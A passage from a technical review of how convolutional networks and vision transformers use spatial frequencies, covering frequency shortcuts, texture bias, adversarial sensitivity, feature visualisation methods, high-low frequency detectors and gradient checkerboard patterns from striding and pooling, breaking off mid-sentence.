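Splitting the spectrum only into "low" and "high" frequencies hides what happens in the middle. Abello, Hirata and Wang (2021), in *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, object that most studies do not divide the spectrum rigorously. They divided the spectrum into non-overlapping bands according to how much energy each contains, then tested the importance of every band. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, summarise this result as a bias towards middle and high frequencies.

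Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, removed frequency bands from the training images and tested the networks on unfiltered ones. They used the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform that JPEG compression applies to blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, giving 64 frequencies per block. Randomly deleting 90% of the lowest quarter of these frequencies reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on Tiny ImageNet (a smaller version of ImageNet) and 35% on ImageNet. Deleting most of the highest quarter had little or no effect except on CIFAR-10.

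Part of the contrast between datasets may come from how the blocks are defined. The lowest quarter reaches roughly 0.25 cycles per pixel, which is 8 cycles across a CIFAR-10 image but 56 across a 224-pixel ImageNet image. On ImageNet, the "low" band therefore includes much of what other studies call fine detail.

Yin and colleagues added one wave of fixed strength to every test image, rather than removing frequencies. They measured the error rate and repeated this for the other waves to map the network's sensitivity. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, ordinary networks made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. However, photographs contain so little fine detail that an added wave of fixed strength can be many times larger than anything at that frequency in the network's usual inputs, so the errors do not mean that networks normally use all those frequencies.

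Training on images with random pixel noise made the CIFAR-10 network less sensitive to high frequencies and more sensitive to the lowest ones. Its accuracy rose from 70% to 92% on images with speckle noise but fell from 82% to 57% on images with reduced contrast. The drop occurred because the network now relied less on fine detail and more on coarse shading, which a change in contrast alters.

### Frequency shortcuts

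A frequency shortcut is a small set of frequencies from which a network can predict a class without using the object's wider structure. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues looked for shortcuts in ten ImageNet classes by removing one frequency at a time from the images of a class and recording how much the network's error rose. They then kept only the 5% of frequencies that mattered most. ResNet-18 still recognised 80% of zebra images from these frequencies, but it also labelled 12% of the images of other animals and vehicles as zebras after the same filtering. In a separate test, the network classified a person in zebra-patterned clothes as a zebra with high confidence.

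Removing frequencies one at a time can miss those that matter as a group. If two waves carry the same information, the network can lose either one and rely on the other, so neither appears important. The method is also slow, taking an estimated 8,500 hours of computing to cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, instead search for whole sets of frequencies in six stages. The first stage divides the spectrum into patches of 56 × 56 frequencies and draws many random selections, each containing 60% of the patches. For each selection, it filters a sample of training images to keep only those frequencies, and computes the network's error for every class. The selections with the lowest error for a class go on to the next stage, which divides them into smaller patches and again keeps 60%. The last stage uses patches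 of 2 × 2 and leaves 0.6⁶ of the spectrum, or about 5%. The search took 220 hours for ResNet-18.

On the ten-class dataset, ResNet-18 recognised 88% of airliners and 90% of oxen from the sets found with the new method, compared with 8% and 2% from those found with the older method.

On the full ImageNet, both convolutional networks and transformers could recognise some classes from 5% of the spectrum. The networks were more accurate on these shortcut classes than on other classes in a newly collected ImageNet test set and in images with added noise, blur or weather effects. They were less accurate on the shortcut classes in cartoons, paintings and toys, which lack the usual textures, and about equally accurate on both groups in sketches. CCT, a transformer with some convolutional layers, had the strongest tendency to learn shortcuts. It was almost equal to ResNet50 in accuracy on ordinary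 images but more accurate on the corrupted ones, at 57.7% against 48.9%.

These comparisons are between classes and between networks, so other differences, such as how easy each class is to recognise, may contribute. The criterion for a shortcut is also based only on how many images of the class the network still recognises after filtering, and a filter can raise that number by making every image resemble the class. In the 2023 experiments, one filter let a network recognise 98% of Siamese cats, but the network also labelled 55% of the other images as Siamese cats. The strongest shortcut in the 2025 search is for "window screen", which ResNet18 recognised in 66% of unfiltered images and 94% of filtered ones. An image made from a few waves tends to look like a mesh, which may explain some of that improvement.

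For pictures of materials, the shortcut can lie in the low frequencies instead. As the previous section described, Şirin and colleagues raised accuracy on tissue, textiles and ground surfaces by removing a few low frequencies from the training and test images. To find out which frequencies the original networks used, they deleted one narrow band at a time from the test images. For ground surfaces, the lowest band alone contributed 28% to accuracy, and 47% when they shrank the images from 224 to 56 pixels per side. They associate the low frequencies with background features such as shading and camera effects.

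Relying on low frequencies made the networks fragile. Artificial fog, which mostly changes low frequencies, cut accuracy by up to 70%, while blur had little effect. Networks trained without low frequencies were up to 40% more accurate in fog. That figure somewhat overstates their advantage, because Şirin and colleagues also filtered the foggy images, which removed much of the fog. Tests on photographs of familiar objects in unfamiliar surroundings, such as rocks or water, provide stronger evidence. Removing low frequencies improved accuracy by 8% in one of these tests and 4% in another.

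Both studies' results make sense if networks use whichever frequencies separate the classes most easily. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues tested this idea on artificial images in which one class contained only one frequency band. ResNet18 learned to recognise that class first, even when that band was the highest. In object photographs the easiest clue is often a surface pattern, and in close-ups of materials it may be the lighting.

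### Texture is not the same as high frequency

Texture and high spatial frequency are different properties, although papers on this subject often use the terms as near-synonyms. A zebra's stripes are a texture, but if the zebra fills the picture, they may repeat only ten times across it, which is a fairly low frequency. The outline of an aeroplane against the sky is shape rather than texture, yet its sharp edge contains waves of every frequency, including the highest. The shortcuts that Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues found included shapes and colours as well as textures.

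The belief that convolutional networks prefer texture comes largely from a 2019 experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, who combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the shape of an aeroplane with the surface of a clock. Networks trained on ImageNet tended to name the texture, while people tended to name the shape. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) traces much of this preference to data augmentation. Training on random crops increased it, while colour distortion, noise and blur reduced it substantially. Noise and blur make fine detail less reliable, so their effect is consistent with a preference for high frequencies as well as with a preference for texture.

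Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, criticise the experiment. The artificial textures still contained colours and pieces of outline. They also covered the background, so the texture class took up more of the image than the shape class. Human participants chose their answers from silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape. Most importantly, a network that prefers one clue when two conflict may not need that clue in an ordinary image.

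Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one clue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but preserves strong edges. They suppressed shape by cutting the image into a grid and shuffling the pieces, using 3 × 3 for global shape and 6 × 6 for local shape. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original images, which belonged to 16 broad categories.

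| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP (vision transformer trained on images and captions) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

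The basic ResNet50 kept about 80% of its accuracy on images with little texture but only 28% after the 6 × 6 shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, meaning the shapes of an object's parts rather than its whole outline.

Burgert and colleagues also measured the high-frequency energy of the altered images. Shuffling left it unchanged, so the fine detail inside each piece, about 37 pixels wide, was not enough for ResNet50 to recognise most objects. The bilateral filter removed only about half of the high-frequency energy and preserved edges, so the 80% doesn't estimate how well the network would do without high frequencies.

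Shuffling also produces unfamiliar images, because the pieces have artificial borders that ordinary photographs don't contain. Modern training often includes augmentations that cut up or mask images, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity of these augmentations to shuffling may have helped some networks.

Reliance on texture also varied with the type of image. In satellite images, where a field or a residential district may have no characteristic outline, suppressing texture substantially lowered accuracy on all five datasets tested. Networks for medical images tended to depend more on colour.

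### Adversarial sensitivity across the spectrum

Adversarial perturbations are also interventions on images, and early work tied them to high frequencies. People can see neither the perturbations nor very fine detail, and blurring or JPEG compression, which discard fine detail, defeated some of the first attacks. Wang and colleagues (2019) add that if a network relies on detail people cannot see, changing that detail will change its output without anyone noticing.

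One simple defence against adversarial attacks is to smooth the kernels in the first layer by mixing each weight with its neighbours, which makes the layer respond less to fine detail. One test of this defence used projected gradient descent, an attack that takes repeated small steps in the direction that raises the error and limits the change to each pixel, here to 3% of the brightness range. The strongest smoothing raised accuracy under attack from 0.3% to 8.6%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 85.6% to 63.1%. A network with adversarial training scored 40.3% under the same attack. Sensitivity to fine detail in the first layer therefore explains only a small part of the vulnerability.

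Yin and colleagues found that perturbations against an ordinary network had roughly equal strength at all frequencies. Relative to photographs, which have little power at the high end, this counts as a lean towards high frequencies. But an attacker who cannot use fine detail can use coarser waves, since the network was sensitive to nearly all of them. They give this as the reason that JPEG compression should not be expected to stop a determined attack. (Adversarial training shifts the perturbations towards low frequencies, with consequences for gradients that a later section takes up.)

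Maiya and colleagues argue that the frequency content of adversarial perturbations depends on the dataset. When they restricted attacks to one frequency at a time, high frequencies did the most damage to ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, while ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet networks were more vulnerable at low and middle frequencies. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports a similar difference, with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks sensitive to both low- and high-frequency perturbations and Tiny ImageNet networks mainly to low ones. The 8 × 8 blocks again make Maiya and colleagues' results harder to compare across datasets, because "low" extends to many more cycles per image on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. However, they report similar behaviour across image sizes.

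### Scrambling phase in neurally guided networks

Even if robust networks rely less on high frequencies, avoiding high frequencies may not be what makes them robust. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, using neurally guided networks. Training teaches such a network to classify images and also pushes its second-to-last layer to resemble activity in one region of the human visual system. Earlier work had found that these networks resist adversarial attacks better than ordinary ones, and that guidance from regions later in the visual pathway gives more protection.

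Shao and colleagues estimated each network's reliance on a frequency band from the share of adversarial perturbation power in that band. Robustness correlated most strongly with reliance on 28 to 56 cycles per image (rank correlation 0.98), a band that earlier research had identified as critical for human object recognition. It also rose with reliance on frequencies below 3.5 cycles (0.87) and fell with reliance on 56 to 112 cycles (−0.81). Robustness also fell with reliance on 7 to 14 cycles (−0.67), so the correlation did not change steadily from low to high frequencies. These correlations are based on only seven guided and four control types of network, and the measure of reliance is itself derived from attacks.

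To test for cause and effect, they imposed the same preferences on networks without neural guidance. They replaced 30% or 50% of the training images with copies whose waves had scrambled phases outside a chosen band. Phase scrambling shifts each wave sideways by a random amount, which removes edges and outlines because they depend on waves lining up. It keeps each wave's amplitude, so the image has as much power at every frequency as before. Unlike filtering, this does not teach the network that some frequencies are absent or faint.

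The manipulation made the networks rely more on the intended bands, but it did not make them much more robust. Networks steered towards 28 to 56 cycles were easier to attack than ordinary ones, and stronger steering made them more vulnerable. Steering towards low frequencies improved robustness slightly at best, even though it shifted reliance much further than neural guidance had. Steering towards both bands at once also lowered robustness. Most of the steered networks resembled the brain data little more than ordinary networks did.

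In a final experiment, Shao and colleagues steered networks away from a frequency band by scrambling only the phases inside it. Robustness fell when they scrambled 28 to 56 cycles, and fell further when they scrambled frequencies below 3.5 cycles. They conclude that the change in frequency reliance is probably a by-product of learning more human-like representations. Their preferred explanation for the robustness is that neural guidance changes how a network groups images of the same object, which would favour stable features at any frequency.

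## Units that respond to fine texture, and how they are visualised

Filtering or scrambling images measures how much a whole network depends on a band of frequencies. Researchers examine single units to find out which parts of the network respond to fine detail and what later layers do with it. A unit here means one feature map, since a kernel computes the same quantity at every position in the image.

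The simplest way to study a unit is to collect the photographs that activate it most. But photographs contain many things, so a unit that is active for dogs on lawns could be responding to fur or to grass. Feature visualisation instead constructs an image by starting from random noise and repeatedly changing it to raise the unit's activation.

### Gradient ascent on an image

Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, credit the method to Erhan and colleagues (2009). It uses the input gradient of the unit's activation, f(x), instead of a class score. The image x moves a small step of size η in the direction of this gradient, and the process repeats hundreds or thousands of times:

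x ← x + η · ∂f/∂x

A unit can be visualised by optimising an image to activate it strongly while the network's weights stay fixed. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, applied this method to GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier also called InceptionV1. Without constraints, the image fills with noise and high-frequency patterns, even with a carefully chosen step size. After many steps, some of what the unit detects in photographs also appears, but the fine patterns still dominate.

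Olah and colleagues do not fully understand why the patterns form. They think that strided and pooling layers, which create checkerboard patterns in gradients, play an important part, and that the patterns are closely related to adversarial perturbations. The patterns usually activate the unit far more strongly than any photograph does, but photographs do not contain them at nearly that strength.

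### Penalties, blurring and random shifts

One remedy subtracts total variation, a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, from the activation. If the penalty uses squared differences, it is about seven times as large for a pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next as for stripes of equal power that repeat every eight pixels. Fine patterns then remain only if they raise the activation by more than the penalty they add.

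Another remedy is to blur the image slightly after every step. If the gradient adds the same amount to a wave at each step and the blur then keeps a fraction ρ of the wave, its strength levels off at ρ/(1 − ρ) times the amount added per step. This multiple is 99 for a coarse wave with ρ = 0.99 and 1 for a fine wave with ρ = 0.5. Olah and colleagues point out that blurring is equivalent to penalising each wave by an amount that depends on its frequency.

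Both remedies also weaken edges, which contain high frequencies and may be what the unit detects. A bilateral filter, which Burgert and colleagues used to suppress texture, reduces this problem somewhat.

Random shifts of the image during optimisation suppress fine patterns without penalising any frequency. A one-pixel alternation can line up with a stride of 2 so that every sampled pixel is bright, but shifting the image by one pixel then makes every sampled pixel dark. A pattern that raised the activation at one step may therefore lower it at the next. The unit still responds to broad stripes after a shift, but at a neighbouring position. Small random rotations and changes of scale also disrupt patterns that depend on exact alignment with the pixel grid.

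### Rescaled Fourier coordinates

Olah and colleagues got their biggest improvement by changing the coordinates in which the ascent takes place. Write aₖ for the amount of wave k in the image, as in the one-layer model earlier, and gₖ = ∂f/∂aₖ for the effect of that wave on the activation. Ordinary gradient ascent adds ηgₖ to aₖ at each step. Now write aₖ = sₖbₖ, where sₖ is the wave's typical amplitude in photographs, and apply gradient ascent to bₖ instead. By the chain rule, ∂f/∂bₖ = sₖgₖ, so bₖ changes by ηsₖgₖ and aₖ changes by sₖ times that amount:

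Δaₖ = η · sₖ² · gₖ

For the waves with 2 and 16 cycles per image compared earlier, sₖ² differs by a factor of 64, so the coarse wave grows 64 times as fast if both have the same effect on the activation. With Adam, which gives every coordinate steps of roughly equal size, the ratio is closer to 8.

This rescaling, a form of preconditioning, does not move the optima. At an optimum, no small change to any wave raises the activation, so every gₖ is zero, and so is every sₖgₖ. Conversely, if every sₖgₖ is zero and no sₖ is zero, then every gₖ is zero. A penalty does move the optimum, to an image where the gradient of the activation balances the gradient of the penalty.

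The path still matters because the activation has many local optima, and different paths can lead to different ones. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* gives this as one reason the choice of coordinates affects the result, along with easier optimisation. The ascent also stops long before it reaches any optimum. Olah and colleagues found that images kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests that preconditioning only speeds up the process. But preconditioning also seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns when they turned off every other remedy, so they left open whether it also leads the ascent to different optima.

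For most of their images, they combined the rescaling with random transformations. They ran 2,560 steps of Adam, and at each step they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, changed its scale by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. They also removed the typical correlations between colours, which a Fourier transform over positions does not remove.

Without rescaling, a Fourier basis would not change the result of plain gradient ascent, for the same reason as in the one-layer model. Zhu and Cangelosi's update rule includes no rescaling, so the suppression of fine noise that they credit to the Fourier representation probably comes from the rule's random transformations.

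### MACO and a fixed magnitude spectrum

Preconditioning slows the growth of high-frequency components but doesn't limit how large they can become. This may be why it works poorly on newer networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues used it to make ten visualisations for each ImageNet class on a vision transformer (*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, 2023). On average, the images had much more high-frequency energy than photographs. Older networks such as VGG did not show this problem.

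The visualisation method MACO fixes the amount of every frequency in advance. It writes each Fourier coefficient as r · e^(iφ), where r is the magnitude and φ the phase. The magnitudes stay at their averages over ImageNet, and gradient ascent changes only the phases. Since edges depend on phase, the method can still produce images of objects. It needs only two random transformations, cropping and added noise.

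Fel and colleagues compared methods by giving class visualisations made for one network to six others. For images made for a ResNetV2, the other networks classified the images as the intended class in 82 to 97% of cases with MACO, and in 20 to 64% with the older Fourier method. In a second test, 174 people viewed visualisations of a unit and then chose which of two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, would activate the unit more. People who had seen MACO images did better than those who had seen images from the older method. The latter group did not do significantly better than people who had seen no visualisations.

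The fixed spectrum is only part of the reason for the improvement. When Fel and colleagues removed the random transformations on one vision transformer, the class score reached 11.7 with MACO and 12.4 with the older method, and the images from both methods were about equally far from real photographs of the class. An image with an ordinary amount of fine detail can therefore activate a class strongly, as long as its phases are free to change.

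MACO gives every image it produces the same amount of fine detail, so a natural-looking result cannot show that a unit ignores fine detail or that it responds to an unusual amount of it. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative visualisation may need to depart from the spectrum of natural images.

### When visualisations mislead

A convincing picture may also have little to do with how a unit responds to photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed this by adding a small classifier to InceptionV1 that could tell, with 99.49% accuracy, photographs from the artificial images produced by the ascent. The added circuit left a unit's output unchanged for photographs but replaced it with that of an unrelated unit for artificial images, so the visualisation could show anything, including the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell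 only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

They then looked for a similar separation in the unaltered network. They visualised the output classes and compared the activations that the visualisations and photographs caused in every layer. Through the first two-thirds of the layers, a visualisation of a class was about as similar to photographs of that class as photographs of unrelated classes were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

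Some feature maps never activate on any ImageNet training image, yet their visualisations look normal. Geirhos and colleagues counted 156 in ResNet-50, or 0.69% of its feature maps, and none in InceptionV1.

They argue on theoretical grounds that the highest point of a function gives little information about the rest of it. In the worst case, even someone who knows which images activate a unit most and least, and both activation values, can predict its response to a new image no better than by guessing the midpoint of those two values. They prove this for neural networks in general and for several simpler classes of function.

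The theorem concerns the worst case, and the method may be much more reliable on trained networks. The layer comparison used visualisations of output classes, so it does not directly test visualisations of early units, which are a few operations away from the pixels. Geirhos and colleagues do not consider the method a dead end. Still, a visualisation full of fine texture is weak evidence on its own that a unit responds to fine texture, because the texture may be a by-product of the gradient ascent. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, compare a visualisation to a variable name in a program, a helpful label that does not fully describe the unit.

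### High-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1

The best-documented units that respond to fine texture are in mixed3a, a layer about a third of the way through InceptionV1. *High-Low Frequency Detectors (2021)* identifies fifteen units there that respond to a high-frequency pattern on one side of their field of view and a low-frequency pattern on the other. The evidence includes visualisations, photographs, artificial test images and the network's weights.

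The visualisations all had this contrast, even when images of the same unit were also optimised to differ from one another. The photographs that activated the units most strongly often showed a sharp, textured object in front of a blurred background, such as the mesh of a microphone or the feathers on a hummingbird's head. But the units also responded to changes in frequency where no object ended, such as between the brushed metal of a music player and its shiny screen, or at the text of a watermark.

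The units were tested on artificial images, each divided by a line into a finely patterned part and a coarsely patterned part. The angle of the line and the ratio of the two frequencies varied across the images. Plots of the responses, called tuning curves, showed that each of the fifteen units responded only to a limited range of angles, and that together they covered all directions.

Such a unit could get its sense of direction in two ways. It could combine earlier units that already respond to a contrast in a particular direction, or it could arrange general texture detectors in space. To find out which, the article examines the weights that connect each detector to the preceding layer, conv2d2. These weights form a table with one entry for every earlier unit c, position p and detector d. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates the table as a sum of two products:

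W(c, p, d) ≈ h(c) · A(p, d) + l(c) · B(p, d)

The lists h and l give each earlier unit a weight of zero or more, so they define two overlapping groups of units. The values in A and B can be positive or negative, and they specify where each group excites or inhibits a detector. The two groups are the same for all the detectors.

Visualising the first group produced a generic fine texture, and visualising the second produced a generic coarse one. A second set of tuning curves used images that were each filled with a single frequency. The first group responded to high frequencies and the second to low ones, mostly regardless of orientation. The test patterns had at most 10 cycles across the image, so "high frequency" here means something coarser than the pixel-to-pixel grain of attribution maps.

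In the spatial weights, the low-frequency group inhibits a detector wherever the high-frequency group excites it, and the reverse. A detector for fine texture on the left therefore computes roughly

ReLU(H_left − H_right + L_right − L_left)

where H and L are the responses of the two groups on each side. If the left side is finely textured and the right side is smooth, H_left and L_right are both 1 and the others are 0, so the output is 2. If both sides have the same texture, the terms cancel. With the sides swapped the sum is −2, which ReLU turns into 0, so the network needs a separate unit for the opposite direction. This is the structure of an edge detector, applied to texture instead of brightness.

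One exception is a unit in conv2d2 that already responds to a contrast between textures, although it seems to contribute mainly by detecting fine texture. InceptionV1 passes signals between these layers through a narrow set of channels. This bottleneck may have made the two groups unusually distinct, but networks without it show similar groups.

The count of fifteen includes only single units, but a network can also spread a feature across several units. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1 (2024)* uses sparse autoencoders to look for such features in the same early layers. Sparse autoencoders are small networks trained to represent a layer's activations as combinations of a few features from a larger set.

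### From texture contrast to object boundaries

In the next layer, mixed3b, the detectors contribute mainly to finding the boundaries of objects. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* ranks the units in mixed3b by the size of their weights from all fifteen detectors. Eight of the top 20 take part in some form of boundary detection. One of them, which responds to vertical boundaries, receives strong excitation from detectors of both directions, so it responds regardless of which side has the finer texture. It also combines their signals with edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines.

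The detectors can also inhibit later units, since a change of texture where an object must be continuous is evidence against that object. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues suggest that high-low frequency detectors may be the most important cue for the boundary units. They also list four larger versions of the detectors in the next layer, mixed4a.

This complicates the debate over texture and shape, because here the network uses texture to find an outline. Accuracy that depends on fine detail does not necessarily come from recognising a surface such as fur or fabric. The weights do not show how much accuracy would fall without these detectors, because boundary units also use other cues.

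### Other networks and the mouse visual cortex

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports similar units in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. They all lie between 29% and 33% of the way through their networks by layer count, and in each network they cover all directions. AlexNet also has some candidate units when trained on Places, a set of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet.

Entezari and Bair had already found such units in AlexNet (*Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity*, 2019). They were looking for counterparts to monkey brain cells that respond more to blurred shapes than to sharp ones. They showed the network 362 simple shapes at seven levels of blur, then examined the photographs that excited or suppressed each unit most. They judged that 36 of the 256 units in the second convolutional layer respond primarily to boundaries between sharp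 and blurred regions. They judged this by eye because their shape test missed many of these units, so the exact number is uncertain. They predicted that the visual cortex might contain similar cells.

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, report cells of this kind in mice. They recorded thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process images, while mice viewed 5,100 ImageNet photographs. They then trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response. They used these models to construct the image predicted to excite a neuron most, and 20 others that differed from one another as much as possible while keeping at least 85% of that predicted response. When they showed the images to the same mice, the 20 varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the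 image predicted to be best.

For many neurons, one part of the visual field had to contain a fixed pattern, while the other could contain any section of a certain texture. In 76.5% of a random sample, the variable part had the higher median frequency. Ding and colleagues also used the models to test outlines of birds filled with one striped pattern and surrounded by another. For 99.1% of neurons, the best image contained a boundary. The two sides differed only in spatial frequency for 39.2% of neurons, only in orientation for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%.

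Ding and colleagues themselves compare the mouse cells to high-low frequency detectors. The match is only partial, because the coarse side of a mouse cell requires a specific pattern, whereas the units in InceptionV1 combine general detectors of fine and coarse texture. The bird experiment also used only convolutional models of the neurons, which might favour such boundaries for reasons unrelated to the neurons. The responses of living mice to the constructed images support the two-part structure more strongly than they support the role of frequency in finding boundaries.

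### Frequency information from layer to layer

High-low frequency detectors compare frequencies early in a network, but later layers may still carry information about how much fine detail an image contains. Kitessa and Zhao (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, measured this in three vision transformers: two versions of CLIP, and DINOv2, which learns from images without captions.

They divided each image's spectrum into 12 bands and computed each band's share of the power. For every band and layer, they used 8,000 images to fit a linear formula that predicts this share from the layer's activations, then tested it on another 2,000 images. The table gives the correlation between predicted and true shares on ImageNet, averaged over the bands.

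| Network | First step (patch embedding) | Middle layer | Last layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.331 | 0.714 | 0.520 | 0.518 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.260 | 0.761 | 0.568 | 0.562 |
| DINOv2 | 0.375 | 0.754 | 0.595 | 0.508 |

Frequency information was easiest to read in the middle layers, at both high and low frequencies. It then declined by roughly equal amounts across the spectrum, so later layers did not selectively remove fine detail. DINOv2 lost further information when it condensed its activations into a single summary vector, with the greatest loss at low to middle frequencies.

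The low values at the first step are partly due to the method. Kitessa and Zhao averaged the patch embedding, which is a linear function of the pixels, over all patches. The light and dark parts of a fine pattern largely cancel in this average, even though the individual patches still contain the pattern. More generally, a linear formula can miss information that a later layer could extract with a non-linear function, so a falling correlation does not prove that the information is gone.

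The results may not carry over to convolutional networks, whose pooling and strided layers reduce the resolution step by step. In InceptionV1, the third layer, conv2d2, already has units that respond generally to fine or coarse texture. This is consistent with frequency information becoming easy to read well before the output, but the circuit analysis does not measure how much remains in the last layers.

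## How striding and pooling put checkerboard patterns into gradients

The arithmetic of backpropagation through strided convolutions and pooling layers creates fine patterns in the input gradient. A single row of pixels is enough to show how they arise.

### A strided convolution in reverse

A convolution with three weights and a stride of 2 turns a row of pixels x into a row y about half as long:

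yⱼ = w₀x₂ⱼ + w₁x₂ⱼ₊₁ + w₂x₂ⱼ₊₂

Let gⱼ be the gradient that backpropagation delivers to yⱼ, and s the class score. By the chain rule, a pixel's gradient is a sum over all the outputs that used the pixel, each multiplied by the weight that connects the two:

∂s/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ gⱼ · wᵢ₋₂ⱼ

The weights are zero outside positions 0 to 2, so each gⱼ adds a scaled copy of the kernel to three pixels. Neighbouring copies start two pixels apart, and their values add up where they overlap. This operation is a transposed convolution, or "deconvolution", which image generators also use to enlarge feature maps in the forward pass. Kinoshita and Kiya (2020) write the gradient of a strided convolution in this form in *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs*.

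Suppose all the weights and incoming gradients equal 1. Pixel 2 gets contributions from y₀ and y₁, so its gradient is 2. Pixel 3 gets one from y₁ only, so its gradient is 1. Away from the edges, the input gradient alternates between 2 and 1, even though the incoming gradient is uniform.

*Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) traces the checkerboards in many computer-generated images to this uneven overlap and points out that it also affects gradients. In two dimensions, the patterns along the two axes multiply. With a 3 × 3 kernel of ones, rows of 4, 2, 4, 2 alternate with rows of 2, 1, 2, 1, so the largest value is four times the smallest.

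The unevenness depends on the size of the kernel. ResNet50 begins with a 7 × 7 convolution with a stride of 2, which uses each pixel three or four times along each axis. In two dimensions, the most-used pixels are therefore used 16 times and the least-used 9 times, which is a fairly small difference. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) explains that a 1 × 1 convolution with a stride of 2 uses only a quarter of its input pixels and sends no gradient to the rest. In the Keras implementation of the original ResNet50, both parallel branches begin with such a convolution wherever the resolution halves after the first few layers, so three quarters of the positions in their shared input have a gradient of exactly zero.

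Trained kernels have positive and negative weights, so contributions can cancel. If the weights are random and independent, the typical size of a sum grows with the square root of the number of contributions, so the ratio for a 3 × 3 kernel is about 2 to 1 instead of 4 to 1.

An even overlap does not guarantee a smooth gradient either. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) give the example of a 2 × 2 kernel with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 and a stride of 2. The kernel covers every pixel exactly once, but one pixel in each 2 × 2 block gets a gradient of −1 and the other three get +1.

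For a uniform incoming gradient and three weights, the alternation disappears only if w₀ + w₂ = w₁, as with the weights 1, 2, 1. More generally, Kinoshita and Kiya state that the kernel must be the convolution of some other filter with a block of equal weights as wide as the stride. They add that training is unlikely to satisfy this condition exactly.

### Several strided layers

When a network has several strided layers, each one enlarges the pattern from the layer above and adds a new alternation. With three weights of 1 in every layer and a uniform gradient at the top, the results are:

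| Strided layers | Gradient along a row | Pattern repeats every | Largest value ÷ smallest, in a row | Same ratio in two dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1 | 2 pixels | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3, 2, 3, 1 | 4 pixels | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 4, 3, 5, 2, 5, 3, 4, 1 | 8 pixels | 5 | 25 |

The pattern therefore contains coarser waves as well as the one-pixel alternation. In a 224-pixel image, waves that repeat every 2, 4 and 8 pixels have frequencies of 112, 56 and 28 cycles per image.

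Ordinary convolutions between the strided layers can weaken the pattern. For example, if a gradient alternates 2, 1, 2, 1, averaging over three neighbouring pixels reduces each value's deviation from the mean from a third of the mean to a ninth. Other kernels may preserve or strengthen the pattern.

*Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* also makes the gradient pattern visible in an experiment with generative adversarial networks. In these, a generator learns to make images using gradients from a discriminator, a second network trained to tell generated images from real ones. The generator in the experiment had no built-in tendency to produce or avoid checkerboards. Its images had strong patterns that repeated every two pixels when the discriminator's first layer had a stride of 2, and very mild patterns when that layer had no stride.

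### Max pooling and average pooling

*ONNXExplainer* (2023) describes the rules that pooling layers follow in the backward pass. Max pooling sends the whole gradient to the pixel that had the largest value in the window and gives the others zero. Average pooling divides the gradient equally among the pixels in the window. If windows overlap, a pixel's gradients from different windows add up. With a 2 × 2 window and an incoming gradient of 1, max pooling gives one pixel 1 and the other three 0, while average pooling gives each pixel 0.25.

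The consequences for spatial frequency are easiest to calculate in one dimension, with windows of two pixels and a stride of 2. A window with incoming gradient g contributes either (g, 0) or (0, g) under max pooling, and (g/2, g/2) under average pooling. At a frequency of f cycles per pixel, the amplitudes of these contributions are:

- max pooling: |g|
- average pooling: |g/2 + (g/2) · e^(−2πif)| = |g| · cos(πf)

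Average pooling and max pooling give the same output at zero frequency. At a quarter of a cycle per pixel, average pooling keeps 71% of the amplitude. At half a cycle per pixel, the Nyquist limit, the two values being pooled are equal in size and opposite in sign, so average pooling cancels them out, while max pooling keeps the full amplitude.

In a whole row, the contributions of different windows can also cancel each other. Suppose that the largest value is equally likely to be on the left or the right of each window, independently of the other windows and of the gradients. The expected power under max pooling is then

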